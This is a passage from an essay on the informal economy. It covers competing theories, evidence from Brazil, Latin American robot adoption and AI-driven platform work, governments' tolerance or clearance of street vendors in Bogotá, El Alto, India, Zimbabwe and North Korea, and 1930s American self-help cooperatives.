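The economists Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer see the informal sector as a separate economy of unproductive firms. In a 2014 article they argued that these firms are typically small, have owners with little education, and seldom become formal or do much business with formal firms. On their account, people work informally because they can't find better work, and the sector shrinks as formal firms grow and hire its workers. Vietnam offers good evidence for this view. After a trade agreement with the United States increased Vietnamese exports, workers moved from informal firms to more productive formal ones, according to a study that Ulyssea and colleagues summarise.

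The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto blames regulation for informality. In the 1980s his institute tried to register a small clothing workshop in Lima by following every legal step, which took 289 days. If capable people stay informal because registration is slow and expensive, making it easier should bring them into the formal economy and let their businesses grow.

Governments and researchers have often tried to get informal firms to register, with disappointing results. In an experiment in Sri Lanka, paying the cost of registration had no effect on whether firms registered. When researchers also offered owners about two months' profits, nearly half registered. A Brazilian programme for very small businesses had no effect when it removed the cost of registering, but raised registration by around 11% once it also cut taxes. Inspections worked better. In the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais,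 a visit from an inspector raised the chance that a firm registered by 21 to 27 percentage points. De Soto's workshop showed that registration could be extremely difficult, but few informal firms seem to stay unregistered for that reason.

The third explanation comes from Alejandro Portes, Manuel Castells and Lauren Benton, who edited a collection of case studies in 1989. They argued that the informal economy is closely tied to formal firms, which use it to get cheap labour and goods. For example, a clothing company can pay a middleman for finished shirts, and the middleman can pay women to sew them at home. The company then owes the women no minimum wage, sick pay or pension.

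Two of the studies that Ulyssea and colleagues review support part of this account. When Peru cut tariffs, formal firms facing import competition saved money by hiring workers informally, and informality rose overall. In Mexico, a study of nearly half a million random workplace inspections found that formal employment at inspected firms was 11% lower a year after the first inspection. The firms made some informal workers formal, but others lost their jobs. These firms had evidently relied on labour they were unwilling or unable to pay for at the legal price.

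Value-added taxes can also keep the two sectors apart, because registered firms can deduct the tax their suppliers have paid, and informal suppliers have paid none. In Brazil, formal firms tend to buy from other formal firms, and informal firms from other informal ones. This pattern fits La Porta and Shleifer's picture of a separate economy better than it fits Portes's.

Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, estimates how common different kinds of informal firm are in Brazil. The model contains firms of varying productivity, which can register or stay informal. Registered firms pay entry costs and taxes, while informal firms risk getting caught, and the risk rises as they grow. After fitting the model to Brazilian data, Ulyssea sorted the informal firms by what they could do in the formal sector:

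| Type of informal firm | Share of informal firms |
|---|---|
| Productive firms that registration costs keep out, as de Soto described | 9.3% |
| Firms that could survive in the formal sector but make more money outside it | 41.9% |
| Firms too unproductive to survive in the formal sector | 48.8% |

The last group, which is the largest, matches La Porta and Shleifer's account. The middle group consists of unregistered firms that profit by evading taxes and rules. These firms may have no dealings with formal firms, so the group does not match Portes's account. The model also includes registered firms that hire people off the books, but the table covers only unregistered firms. The figures can therefore help compare de Soto's explanation with La Porta and Shleifer's, but they don't show how important subcontracting is. They also count firms rather than workers and come from a model of one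 country.

The explanations imply different amounts of bargaining power. Formal firms that depend on women sewing shirts at home would lose something if the women stopped, although any one woman would be easy to replace. If the women sell only to their neighbours, formal firms would lose almost nothing. Nearly half of Brazil's informal firms are too unproductive to compete in the formal sector, which suggests that many of the people running them offer little that formal firms need. Even a formal firm that depends on cheap home sewing would stop depending on it once a machine could sew for less.

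### Where the customers' money comes from

Informal workers can depend heavily on formal firms even if those firms do not depend on them. Their customers often earn wages in offices and factories, and a hairdresser or food vendor can sell only to people nearby. In developing economies, about 72% of service firms are informal, compared with 33% of manufacturers, according to *Key findings and policy messages*. Much of what informal workers sell also comes from formal firms. A vendor may buy soap, soft drinks and phone chargers from a wholesaler supplied by large factories.

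Suppose a vendor sells 100 worth of goods a day, pays the wholesaler 75, spends 5 on renting a cart and keeps 20. If a nearby office lays off staff and sales fall 40%, to 60, the wholesaler's bill falls to 45 but the cart still costs 5. The vendor then keeps 10, half as much as before.

Other money reaches informal workers through subcontracting, remittances and government payments. A bricklayer with no formal employer may live on building houses for families whose relatives send money from abroad. Government payments can also support formal jobs. Where Brazil's cash-transfer programme, Bolsa Família, expanded most in 2009, the number of formal jobs was up to 2% higher two years later, probably because families also spent the money at registered businesses. In the local income formula, such spending is the part of the inflow that leaks out of the informal economy.

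The World Bank study found that informal output rises and falls with formal output, though by less. Elgin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the size of the swings in formal and informal output. Both studies found that informal employment stays fairly steady. If informal output falls in a recession while the number of workers does not, each worker produces less on average, so the informal economy can keep people working while their earnings fall.

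### Brazil after the tariff cuts

Brazil's tariff cuts between 1990 and 1995 offer a good test of whether informal work can absorb people who lose formal jobs. The average import tariff fell from 30.5% to 12.8%. Clothing and rubber producers lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farmers lost very little. Regions that made clothing or rubber therefore suffered much more than farming regions.

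Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, used these differences to measure the effects on workers. They calculated how much the tariff cuts hurt each of 405 regions, based on its industries before the cuts, and used censuses to compare changes in employment up to 2000 and 2010. The government had cut the highest tariffs most, and the pattern of protection dated from 1957, so regions were unlikely to have received larger cuts because of how they were doing in 1990. The study also controls for earlier trends.

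By 2000, the share of working-age people without any job had risen by 3.0 percentage points more in a region whose tariff cut was 10 points larger. By 2010 that difference had largely disappeared, but the informal share of the working-age population had risen by 5.3 points more. Informal work accounted for the whole recovery in employment, and much of the later increase was in self-employment. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak call informal work a "fallback" and conclude that many people who lost formal jobs spent years without work before settling for it.

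The effects reached people whose industries had never competed with imports. Among people who worked in services such as shops or restaurants, those in a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut spent 5.7 fewer months in formal work between 1990 and 2010, out of an average of 129. Local businesses lost customers, and people who might have moved to a factory job could no longer find one. Yet few people moved to regions that were doing better.

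Informal earnings recovered too. By 2000 they had fallen by about 4.3% more in a region with a 10-point larger cut, but by 2010 the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Formal earnings in regions with larger cuts kept falling relative to other regions. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak had expected the arrival of so many new workers to lower informal earnings. They suggest that poorer customers switched to the cheaper goods that informal businesses sell, but they had no spending data to test this.

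The study's censuses did not follow the same people over time, so the path from a lost job to informal work is an inference from regional totals. The inference is reasonable because few people moved between regions. The study also measures only how harder-hit regions did relative to others. Those other regions kept buying goods, paying taxes and sending money, and imports became cheaper. A shock that hit every region at once might leave informal workers with far fewer customers.

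The fallback also took a long time to appear. Employment recovered at some point between 2000 and 2010, at least five years after the main tariff cuts ended. A worker negotiating with an employer gains little bargaining power from a fallback that will be available only in a decade.

Ulyssea and colleagues report that after Brazil's tariff cuts, informality rose more in regions with weak enforcement of labour law, but unemployment did not rise there. Formal factories in these regions were also more likely to survive, probably because they could hire workers informally. In a later model of the Brazilian economy, however, people were better off overall with stricter enforcement, even though unemployment was higher. Informality can therefore be what the review calls an "unemployment buffer" without making people better off.

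### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Robots replace workers directly, whereas tariffs expose them to competition from workers abroad. Brambilla and colleagues studied what happened as factories in Latin America's three largest economies installed industrial robots. Mexico had 2,500 robots in 2004 and 20,000 in 2016. Over the same period, Brazil's total grew from 200 to over 10,000, while Argentina, which had almost none at the start, reached 2,000.

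Brambilla and colleagues compared 91 urban areas and states, estimating each one's exposure to robots from the industries it had before the robots arrived. Areas that made cars, for example, were much more exposed than areas that made furniture. Factories might also install robots because the local economy is booming, which would hide some of the harm to workers. So they used the spread of robots through the same industries in 22 European countries to isolate the part of the growth in robot use that came from better and cheaper technology.

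In an average year, exposure grew by 0.027 robots per thousand workers. This raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and the informal share of employees by 0.23 points, relative to an area with no such growth. The effects were largest among young people and close to zero among people over 50. Unemployment rose mainly among people with little schooling, and informality mainly among those who had finished secondary school.

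Brambilla and colleagues conclude that informal work reduced the harm from robots. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that robots destroyed formal jobs, because the informal share of employment can rise even if nobody finds informal work. Suppose an area has 60 formal and 40 informal employees, and robots replace 5 of the formal ones. The informal share rises from 40% to about 42% even if all 5 remain unemployed. A better test is whether the number of informal and self-employed workers grew. The estimates suggest that it did, but they are too imprecise to rule out no increase.

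The effects are also surprisingly large for so few robots. Brambilla and colleagues warn that their measure may pick up other kinds of automation, such as new software, introduced at the same time. Like the tariff study, their study compares places with one another. Informality was falling in Argentina and Brazil during this period, so in many places robots probably slowed its decline.

### Whether AI will close the refuge

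Brambilla and colleagues suggest that digital platforms may have made it easier for young people to enter informal work. Someone with a car or motorbike can start driving for a ride-hailing app within days. Platform drivers are not always strictly informal, since some countries register and tax them. Malaysia's Gig Workers Act of March 2026 extends social security to them without making them employees. People who lose other jobs often turn to driving, but AI can now do this work. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and passengers can book them through Uber in some of the American cities.

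A driverless car can reduce drivers' pay before it replaces any of them. Suppose a platform pays a driver 14 for a trip, and the driver spends 6 on fuel and the car and keeps 8. If a driverless car can make the same trip for 12, the platform has no reason to pay a driver more than 12, and the driver's income drops to 6. Restrepo's model has the same ceiling on wages. In a poorer city where the platform pays a driver only 2 for the trip, the cost of the driverless trip would have to fall from 12 to 2 before it put any pressure on the driver's pay. Low pay may therefore protect drivers in poor countries for longer.

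Anthony Tan, the head of the Southeast Asian platform Grab, expects AI to help informal workers. Tan (2026) writes in *AI and the Informal Economy* that drivers' average earnings per hour online rose by 5.5% last year, helped by software that predicts where the next job will be. An AI assistant for restaurants and shops contributed to a 15% rise in sales. Grab also uses AI to judge who can repay a loan. It lent $3.2 billion last year, and 68% of borrowers had never had formal credit.

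Tan has a commercial interest in this argument. Grab earns money from the trips, orders and loans that its software arranges, and Tan asks governments to pay for AI training and to stop judging policy mainly by how many workers become formal. The figures also lack a comparison with similar people who did not use the tools. Drivers' earnings could have risen because fares went up, and the merchants who adopted the assistant may already have been growing faster than others. Hourly earnings don't reflect changes in how many hours of work drivers can get.

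Even if the figures are right, they cover AI that helps drivers find passengers, so they are little guide to what will happen when a car needs no driver. Grab has invested in WeRide, a Chinese company that makes driverless vehicles, and software that predicts demand could direct those vehicles as easily as it directs people. Truthdig's *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026) argues that experience in the gig economy gives reason to doubt the World Bank's optimism about AI's benefits for workers unless regulation is strong.

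Most informal work is harder to automate than taxi driving, or pays too little to be worth automating. A machine to cook and sell dumplings on a crowded pavement would have to cost less than the vendor, who may earn a few dollars a day. AI could still hurt the vendor by taking customers' jobs and by sending more people into the same trade. If 1,000 drivers in a city share weekly fares of 100,000, each gets 100. If 250 people who have lost office jobs start driving, each driver gets 80. If passengers then spend a fifth less because they have also lost income, each driver gets 64. Driverless cars that take a quarter of the remaining trips would reduce that to 48, so direct automation would account for less than a third of the total loss.

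Rich countries have the least informal work to fall back on, which will be a problem for many office workers if AI displaces them there first. In India or Nigeria, a displaced clerk would join a huge informal economy with established markets, suppliers and customs, but also many competitors. In western Europe, the informal sector is small, and people who trade without permits face stricter enforcement.

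## When governments give way to informal traders and when they clear them out

How strictly a government enforces its rules on street trading is partly a political choice. Most cities ban or limit unlicensed vending, because stalls can block traffic and take customers from shops that pay rent and tax. Yet many leave thousands of unlicensed vendors alone. The political scientist Alisha Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, argues that politicians often hold the police back on purpose to win poor people's votes. The more usual explanation is that poor countries can't afford enough police and inspectors. If Holland is right, informal traders may have bargaining power with governments even when no employer needs them.

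Governments gave way to informal traders in Bolivia in 2003, in India in 2014 and, partially, in North Korea in 2010. Zimbabwe's government destroyed informal traders' stalls and homes in 2005.

### Why mayors leave vendors alone

Holland counts leaving vendors alone as forbearance only if the government could clear them away and remains free to do so later. This excludes a government with no inspectors, which is too weak to enforce the law, and one that licenses every vendor, which has changed the law.

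Street vendors can benefit a lot when a government chooses not to enforce the law against them. In Lima, vendors valued a place on a central street at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest welfare programme paid poor families about $115, according to Holland's *Why all the illegal street vending*. A mayor who leaves a vendor alone therefore provides more than thirteen times as much as the programme does without drawing on the budget, although the burden falls on pedestrians and shopkeepers.

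A promise not to enforce the law is also easier to believe than a promise of new jobs. A mayor can hold back the police immediately, but a jobs programme takes money and staff, and Latin American welfare programmes have often failed to reach people without formal jobs.

Holland tested this idea in a survey of 900 voters in Bogotá, Colombia. Each person heard about an imaginary candidate for mayor who promised either to clear away unlicensed vendors or to respect their right to work until the government could offer them other jobs. Each person also heard about a candidate who promised either job programmes for unskilled workers or less bureaucracy for businesses. Holland asked how likely each candidate was to promote the interests of the poor.

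| Candidate's promise | Respondents who thought the candidate unlikely to favour the poor |
|---|---|
| Clear away unlicensed vendors | 78% |
| Leave vendors alone until there are other jobs | 33% |
| Cut bureaucracy so that businesses can create jobs | 59% |
| Run job programmes for unskilled workers | 57% |

Respondents saw almost no difference between the two promises about jobs, but a 45-point difference between the two about vendors. Among poor voters, 60% thought a candidate who would leave vendors alone served their interests, compared with 25% for one who would clear vendors away.

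In Bogotá, public dislike of confiscation protects unlicensed vendors more than support for their trade does. Only 30% of respondents approved of unlicensed vending, but 86% opposed confiscating vendors' goods.

Real mayors seem to make the same calculation. From 2003, Bogotá's mayors drew their strongest support from poor voters, and operations against vendors fell sharply even as the police budget grew. One of them, Luis Garzón, said he was "not going to tell the police to repress". In Lima, where each district elects its own mayor, Holland found that poor districts ran fewer operations than richer ones, although they often had more vendors. Santiago, Chile, has the same pattern. One well-trained police force serves the whole city, so weak policing is unlikely to be the reason.

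The evidence from Santiago covers only 34 districts, and Holland advises "substantial caution" about the statistical model in the appendix to *Forbearance*. Farah (2022), in *Book review*, raises a similar concern about Holland's later book, one part of which relies on 36 observations. Poor districts may also have fewer shopkeepers to complain about vendors, which would produce the same pattern even if mayors never thought about votes. But when Holland asked local officials directly about votes, they said they expected mayors to lose support by clearing vendors in poor districts and to gain it in richer ones.

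Vendors might also buy tolerance with bribes. Holland argues that politicians withhold punishment for payments as well as votes. Officials in Santiago told Holland that police corruption played little part, and vendors agreed. But at Gamarra, a huge clothing market in Lima, a vendors' representative called the crowded pavements "the mayor's business". *Legalized Extortion* (2021), which reports the remark, describes a criminal organisation with members in state posts.

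A mayor can withdraw forbearance at any time, and so can demand something for continuing it. A vendor whose spot is worth $1,560 a year might pay several hundred dollars to keep it, much as the workers in the earlier example paid 13 to be left alone. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Holland described forbearance as a political favour, unlike a formal benefit that people are entitled to as citizens.

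Governments may also stop needing to tolerate informal trade. Farah recounts that Istanbul became stricter with vendors and squatters as inequality fell and the middle class grew. Holland expects governments to enforce vending laws more readily when they provide more benefits in kind. If people displaced by AI received generous public support, officials might therefore be quicker to clear away their stalls.

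### El Alto's blockades in 2003 and 2026

El Alto, in Bolivia, is on the high plain above La Paz, the seat of government. Main roads into La Paz run through El Alto, and fuel for La Paz comes from a plant in El Alto's Senkata district. According to *Reading the City as (Social) Movement* (Arbona, 2005), El Alto had about 650,000 residents at the time of the 2003 uprising, and an estimated 70.6% of its workers depended on the informal economy. In 2000 those workers numbered more than 195,000, nearly three times as many as in 1989.

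They were unusually well organised. *El Alto, Ciudad Rebelde* (Lazar, 2006) describes how the traders in each street market form an association, which controls who may sell there, sets stall sizes and settles quarrels. The associations belong to a citywide traders' federation, which belongs to a regional workers' organisation. Minibus drivers have unions that share out the profitable routes. Residents of each neighbourhood also elect a council, and these councils have their own federation.

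The thesis *Disobedient markets* argues that a state that can't stop illegal vending may prefer to pay vendors to form associations that regulate themselves. In El Alto, the associations did much of the regulating of markets, but the same authority allowed them to close the markets in a protest.

Associations could also fine members who stayed away from marches. One trader told Lazar of fines of 30 or 40 bolivianos, when 30 was worth about $4.50. A vendor who makes 20 bolivianos a day would lose that income by marching, but would pay a fine of at least 30 if she stayed away. The fine makes the threat of a blockade more credible, because members can no longer save money by leaving the protest to others. It is also hard on the poorest. One vendor whom Arbona quotes said that on protest days "we do not have food to give our children". Lazar adds that members usually agreed with a protest's aims,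 and that leaders risked losing members' support if they called too many marches or set the fines too high.

Residents first used this power in September 2003 to make a modest demand. The city government wanted new procedures for registering houses, which neighbourhood leaders saw as a way to tax the poor. Residents blocked the main roads for 48 hours, and the city dropped the plan. Larger protests were already growing against the national government's plan to export natural gas. On 20 September, soldiers went to free tourists trapped by a peasant blockade, and six peasants and a soldier died. On 8 October, El Alto's federation of neighbourhood councils called an indefinite general strike.

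Traders closed their markets except for two hours at dawn, and residents threw stones at buses that kept running. Neighbourhood councils organised barricades, and some recorded who turned up. Food became scarce in El Alto as well as La Paz, according to ICT's *Bolivia Marks 10-Year Anniversary of Historic Gas War Rebellion*, so neighbours cooked together. Cooking together made the strike easier to sustain, as it did in the earlier blockade example.

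The government needed to reopen the roads and get fuel to La Paz. Soldiers escorting petrol tankers out of Senkata killed 38 people over one weekend, by Lazar's count. *Mass Protest and State Repression in Bolivian Political Culture* (Bjork-James, 2020) reports that one in seven Bolivians joined the protests of September and October, and that the military response killed at least 59 civilians. When the crackdown failed, President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada resigned and left for the United States, less than two weeks after the strike began.

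Other groups helped El Alto's traders bring down President Sánchez de Lozada. Peasants had blocked roads since September, miners marched to the city, and middle-class residents of La Paz went on hunger strike. The killings helped the protest spread. Bjork-James argues that Bolivian governments since 1982 had generally avoided deadly force, which many people associated with the earlier dictatorships. Sánchez de Lozada could order soldiers to clear the roads, but only by using deadly force, which much of the country would not accept.

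The next president, Carlos Mesa, held a referendum on gas but faced new protests and resigned in June 2005. Voters elected Evo Morales that December, and his government took a larger share of gas revenue for the state. Despite these large political changes, Arbona found that members of El Alto's strike committees were as poor as before. Protesters had learned to expect broken promises. Lazar describes a regular cycle in which people protest, the government negotiates and signs an agreement but then breaks it, and they protest again. Informal traders also used protest against one another. In a dispute between two groups of fish sellers, the regional authorities favoured the group that had marched.

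In 2026, a much longer blockade had a different result. El Alto's markets were quiet for 51 days, and thousands of workshops stopped their machines (Quispe, *Cuando el diálogo llega tarde*, 2026). Eight in ten residents live from informal trade, so they bore much of the loss. By day 44, traffic was moving again on several main roads (Quisbert, *Gobierno reporta el levantamiento de bloqueos en varios sectores de El Alto*, 2026). Two days later, the city's mayor asked protesters, especially those from the countryside, not to cut off water and electricity, and told them people must know how to win and lose (Erbol, *Alcalde de El Alto ve que la normalidad retorna paulatinamente*, 2026).

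President Rodrigo Paz stayed in office in 2026, although the blockade lasted several times as long as the 2003 blockade of the same city. Erbol's *Paz en El Alto* (2026) reports that in July he opened a newly paved avenue in El Alto and urged residents to tell their neighbours to reject blockades. Paz also said that the blockades had disrupted food supplies and exports, so the protesters had clearly harmed the country. In 2003 El Alto's own associations had enforced the strike, and killings by the army had widened support for it.

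### India's law for street vendors

Indian vendors won legal protection without stopping anything the government depended on. The Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union founded in Ahmedabad in 1972, organised self-employed women, including vegetable sellers. It negotiated with city officials and went to court when they tried to move vendors. In 1989 the Supreme Court recognised street trading as an occupation the constitution protects, subject to regulation. A national association of vendors' groups formed in 1998. In 2010 the court told the government to pass a law, and Parliament did so in February 2014, a few weeks before a general election.

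Nobody knows exactly how many people the law covers. Rattan's *Street Vendors Act 2014* gives a national total of 1.7 to 2.5 million street vendors. It also cites India's 2004 policy on street vendors, which estimated that they made up 2.5% of a city's population. These figures are inconsistent, since India had roughly 290 million city dwellers in 2001, and 2.5% of them would be about 7 million.

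India's Street Vendors Act requires each town to set up a vending committee, with vendors holding at least 40% of the seats. The committee surveys the town's vendors, issues certificates and plans where people may trade. According to WIEGO's *India's Street Vendor Protection Act*, a plan can allow vending all day in some places, limit it to certain times in others and ban it elsewhere. Authorities may not evict existing vendors before the survey is complete. In principle, this gives vendors a legal right, whereas before they relied on officials' tolerance.

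Towns have been slow to carry out the law. NDTV reported a parliamentary committee's finding that, after seven years, several states had not surveyed their vendors, formed committees or marked out vending zones. WIEGO cites parliamentary findings that only 1,169 of 4,372 towns (27%) had vending plans. The Centre for Civil Society, an Indian think tank, found that a third of the 7,263 towns it had data on had formed committees. Just over half of those committees met the rules on vendors' seats, so only about one town in six had a compliant committee.

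India's government has since told Parliament that 3,471 cities had completed surveys and that vendors had received more than 3.88 million certificates. That is more than the lower national estimate of the number of vendors and a little over half of the 7 million implied by the population rule. The share would be smaller today because India's cities have grown. Yadav, Pathak and Ganesh (2025), in *Balancing Rights and Regulation*, still found delays in forming committees, uneven application from place to place and conflicts with other laws.

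A national loan scheme for vendors required states to issue the rules that the Act needed, and an official told ThePrint that this pushed them to do so. Uttarakhand, a northern state, issued its vending scheme in June 2020, six years after Parliament passed the law. The loans gave states their own reason to cooperate with an Act that national politicians could take credit for, while local officials had to find the space and deal with complaints from shopkeepers and residents.

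Vendors can use the law even where officials neglect it. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court (2025) barred the authorities from evicting one vendor from his usual spot, as long as he built nothing permanent there, and allowed him to take part in a survey that the local committee was still carrying out. Eleven years after the Act passed, he still had to go to court to enforce his right, which few vendors can easily afford to do.

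### Zimbabwe's demolitions in 2005

Zimbabwe had far more informal traders for its size than India had vendors. Anna Tibaijuka, the United Nations envoy who investigated the demolitions, reported that 3 to 4 million Zimbabweans worked informally in 2005, compared with about 1.3 million in formal jobs. The government relaxed planning rules in 1994 so that people could run small businesses at home, and for years officials tolerated markets and backyard houses that broke the remaining rules.

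In May 2005 police began to demolish homes and small businesses in a campaign the government called Operation Murambatsvina, which IRIN's *Stinging UN report condemns evictions* translates as "Clean Out Garbage". Tibaijuka estimated that 700,000 people, about 6% of the population, lost their homes, their livelihoods or both, and that another 2.4 million suffered indirectly. Her estimate used government figures, which listed 92,460 homes and 32,538 small businesses destroyed.

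The minister responsible for housing, Ignatius Chombo, told IRIN that the evicted people had lived in illegal settlements and that the UN could not "sanction illegality". The rules had remained law while people built their lives expecting that nobody would enforce them, so the government could end its forbearance and destroy what they had built without passing a new law.

The government also had little electoral reason to hold back. In the parliamentary election of March 2005, the ruling party, ZANU-PF, won most of its seats in the countryside, while the opposition won nearly every seat in the two largest cities. The demolitions began seven weeks later, with no national election due for years. Many Zimbabweans concluded that the government was punishing opposition voters or scattering people who might revolt. Punishing opposition voters can't have been the only motive, because police also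 demolished the homes of ZANU-PF supporters and veterans of the independence war. The government also wanted to suppress illegal dealing in foreign currency, much of which it blamed on street traders.

Traders had few ways to resist. They had associations, but none with as much authority as those in El Alto, and a two-day national strike in June drew little support. Refusing to sell food and household goods would have added little pressure, because the police were already stopping them from trading. Most of their customers were other poor people in the cities, so the shortage had little effect on ministers.

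Tibaijuka called on the government to stop the demolitions, compensate the victims and punish those responsible. The government announced a rebuilding programme but built only a few thousand homes in its first year. Informal trade returned because people still had no other work. In 2014, Zimbabwe's statistical agency classed more than 90% of employed people as informally employed. People had lost their homes, stock and savings in the operation and had been given nothing else to live on. President Robert Mugabe stayed in power until 2017.

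### North Korea's attack on its markets

North Korean traders could not turn to elections or courts, and they had no right to organise. Until the 1990s, most townspeople depended on state rations. When the rations failed, famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, and survivors traded whatever they could grow, make or smuggle from China. Women ran most of the stalls, because the state required men to report to official jobs even when those jobs paid almost nothing. Over the following decade, markets came to supply much of the population with food and income.

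The government tolerated the markets but repeatedly tried to limit them. In 2005 it banned private grain sales, and later it barred younger women from trading. On 30 November 2009 it targeted traders' savings by replacing the country's currency. *The Winter of Their Discontent* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) reports that a central bank official openly said the aim was to curb private trade.

People had to exchange 100 old won for 1 new won, and each household could exchange only a limited amount. After what Facts and Details' *North Korean Devalues Its Currency in 2009 and the Chaos That Followed* describes as widespread protests, the government raised the limit to 150,000 old won in cash, about $60, and 300,000 in bank savings. Even under the higher limit, a trader with a million old won at home, worth about $400, could have exchanged only 150,000 of it, for 1,500 new won. The other 850,000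 would have become worthless, while a state employee with no savings would have lost nothing.

State employees were even supposed to gain, because the government kept paying them the same number of won in new notes that were each meant to be worth 100 old ones. But the government did not have enough goods to sell them, so prices soared. It also banned foreign currency, which many traders used for savings and for buying Chinese goods. Traders who couldn't tell what their stock would be worth the next day kept it off the market. They didn't need to organise, since each had a reason to hold on to goods while money was losing its value.

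Days after North Korea announced the currency reform, Frank (2009) suggested in *Currency Reform and Orthodox Socialism in North Korea* that it might prove a short-term victory for the North. Haggard and Noland expected the reform to reduce people's welfare and require still more repression, because the state could not supply the goods itself.

By February 2010 the government was retreating. The premier, Kim Yong-il, apologised to a meeting of officials for "causing pain among the people", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010). The aid group Good Friends, cited in the same article, reported talk inside the country that hunger could start an uprising. These accounts of the public mood come from informants and are hard to check, but the policy did change. Noland wrote that the government appeared to be accepting the reopening of the markets.

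The government let people trade again but did not return the savings it had confiscated. Traders also gained no say over later policy. Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, mostly left the markets alone for several years, and by 2018 satellite images showed more than 400 official ones. Their stall fees had become a source of income for the state.

North Korea's government tightened control again after 2020. It closed the border during the pandemic, which cut off most Chinese goods, and put foreign trade back under central direction. It also opened more state grain shops and restricted private sales of rice and maize. Since 2023, selling arms to Russia has given it another source of money, fuel and food. The state still can't supply everything people buy in markets, but it depends on private traders less than it did in 2010 and has taken back some of what it conceded then.

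### Votes, roads, fees and substitutes

Governments might give way for any of four reasons: they want traders' votes, they need roads that traders control, their officials collect fees from the trade, or they have nothing to replace the market with. The table compares these explanations with the four cases.

| Case | Votes | Control of roads | Fees to officials | Substitute for the market | Result |
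|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Alto, 2003 | Next presidential election nearly four years away | Strong | Little sign that they mattered | None at short notice | President resigned |
| India, 2014 | General election weeks away | Not used | Common, and the law threatened them | Too few formal jobs | Law passed, slowly carried out |
| Zimbabwe, 2005 | Most cities backed the opposition | Not used | Gave no protection | None | Mass demolition |
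| North Korea, 2009–10 | No free elections | None | Common | None in 2010, partial after 2020 | Markets reopened, savings lost |

Votes explain some of the difference between India and Zimbabwe. But even 7 million Indian vendors would have been less than 1% of the electorate in 2014, so their own votes could not have decided the election. They also had support from their families, their customers and people who disliked seeing the police seize a poor woman's vegetables, as most people in Bogotá did. People displaced by AI could be a much larger share of voters than India's vendors were. But as in Zimbabwe, even a large group has little electoral influence if the ruling party can win without it.

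Control of roads helps explain El Alto's success in 2003, but the events of 2026 show that it was not enough by itself. Blockades are also better suited to demands that a government can meet quickly. A city can drop a registration plan in an afternoon, so a 48-hour blockade can be worth the lost income. India's vendors needed thousands of towns to conduct surveys and hold committee meetings for years, and the vendors could not have stopped working for that long. The courts and the loan scheme could keep pressure on the towns while the vendors continued trading.

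Fees give officials a reason to protect a market, but they can only protect it from people they can influence. A policeman who takes a bribe can ignore a stall until a minister orders its demolition. Traders in Zimbabwe and North Korea had paid local officials, but these payments could not stop campaigns directed from the capital. Fees may also have slowed reform in India, because officials who profit from extortion lose money when vendors get certificates. Rattan lists extortion among the problems the Act was meant to solve.

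The lack of a substitute explains North Korea's retreat better than anything else, and it fits the later return of state control. Yet Zimbabwe's government had no substitute either, and it still cleared the traders out. The difference is that in North Korea the families of soldiers, police and officials also bought food in the markets, so the shortages reached people whose loyalty the government needed. In Zimbabwe, the losses fell mainly on poor city dwellers whose support ZANU-PF could do without. Closing a market harms a government only if it hurts people the government depends on, and closing one where displaced people traded only with one another might not hurt any of them.

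## Cooperatives of the unemployed in the United States in the 1930s

During the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job, some of the unemployed formed self-help cooperatives. Members worked for food, fuel and housing and exchanged services with one another. Unlike the traders in El Alto, India and Zimbabwe, who sold their goods for money, they tried to supply themselves almost without it. According to Coffey (2023), in *Build a Fence Around Los Angeles*, half a million households took part during the 1930s. No other case in a rich country comes closer to displaced workers building their own economy.

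### Firewood and fruit in Seattle

Students and teachers from Seattle's labour college founded the Unemployed Citizens' League in the summer of 1931. The League demanded public works that would pay at least $1 million in wages, and in the meantime its members began to supply themselves. Landowners let them cut down trees for free, city departments lent equipment, and petrol companies gave fuel for the saws and trucks (B. C., 1931, *The Unemployed Citizens League of Seattle*). Each woodcutter received a share of the wood, and the League kept some for widows and people unable to work. By February 1932, fourteen branches had cut 1,000 cords (128,000 cubic feet) of wood (Jasmine Kelly, *UCL Branch activities*).

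Members also collected crops that farmers could not sell. Summer Kelly reports in *Self-Help Activists* that one branch brought in about 21 tons of fruit and vegetables in six weeks of 1932, and that the county spent only $1.28 a ton on petrol to move them. Another branch fetched four and a half tons of peaches that had been rotting on the trees in the Yakima Valley. Members canned fruit, mended shoes, cut hair, sewed quilts and handed out supplies at neighbourhood depots called commissaries. Some owners of empty houses let families facing eviction live in them rent-free.

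*Northwest Unemployed Organize* (Brannin, 1932) reports that by June 1932 the League claimed 13,000 families with 50,000 members. That would have been about one in seven people in Seattle. But the owners of the wood, peaches and houses could not sell or let them at the time, so they lost little by giving them away.

### Labour for carrots in Los Angeles

In early 1932 an unemployed veteran in Compton, a small town south of Los Angeles, took an empty sack to nearby farms and offered to work for vegetables. Neighbours joined him, and within a few months 2,500 families had enrolled. The growers, many of them Japanese, kept the best produce and gave the pickers the second and third grades. Two days' work a week entitled a family to a week's food, if there was enough, as Leab explains in *Barter and Self-Help Groups 1932-33*.

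Suppose a grower's best carrots would sell for $14 and the misshapen ones for nothing, but hiring pickers would cost $16. The grower would lose money by harvesting, so he or she leaves the carrots to rot. If unemployed people pick the carrots in return for the misshapen ones, the grower makes $14 and the pickers get food.

*Whither Self-Help?*, by the economists Taylor and Kerr (1934), surveyed the Californian cooperatives. At their peak, the cooperatives in Los Angeles County had 75,000 member families, about half of them active. Active families received up to 50% or 75% of a minimum food budget, in food that included far too many carrots and oranges and too little meat, flour and other staples.

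Most of these groups shared out food according to need. The Unemployed Exchange Association in Oakland, California, instead credited members with 100 points for every hour of work, which they could spend on food, dental care or medical treatment. It also refused donations, even when that meant its members ate less. Other groups issued scrip, paper notes that members could spend within the group, as Argentine barter clubs did seventy years later. By 1934, the scrip schemes in Los Angeles had almost disappeared.

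### What an hour's work was worth

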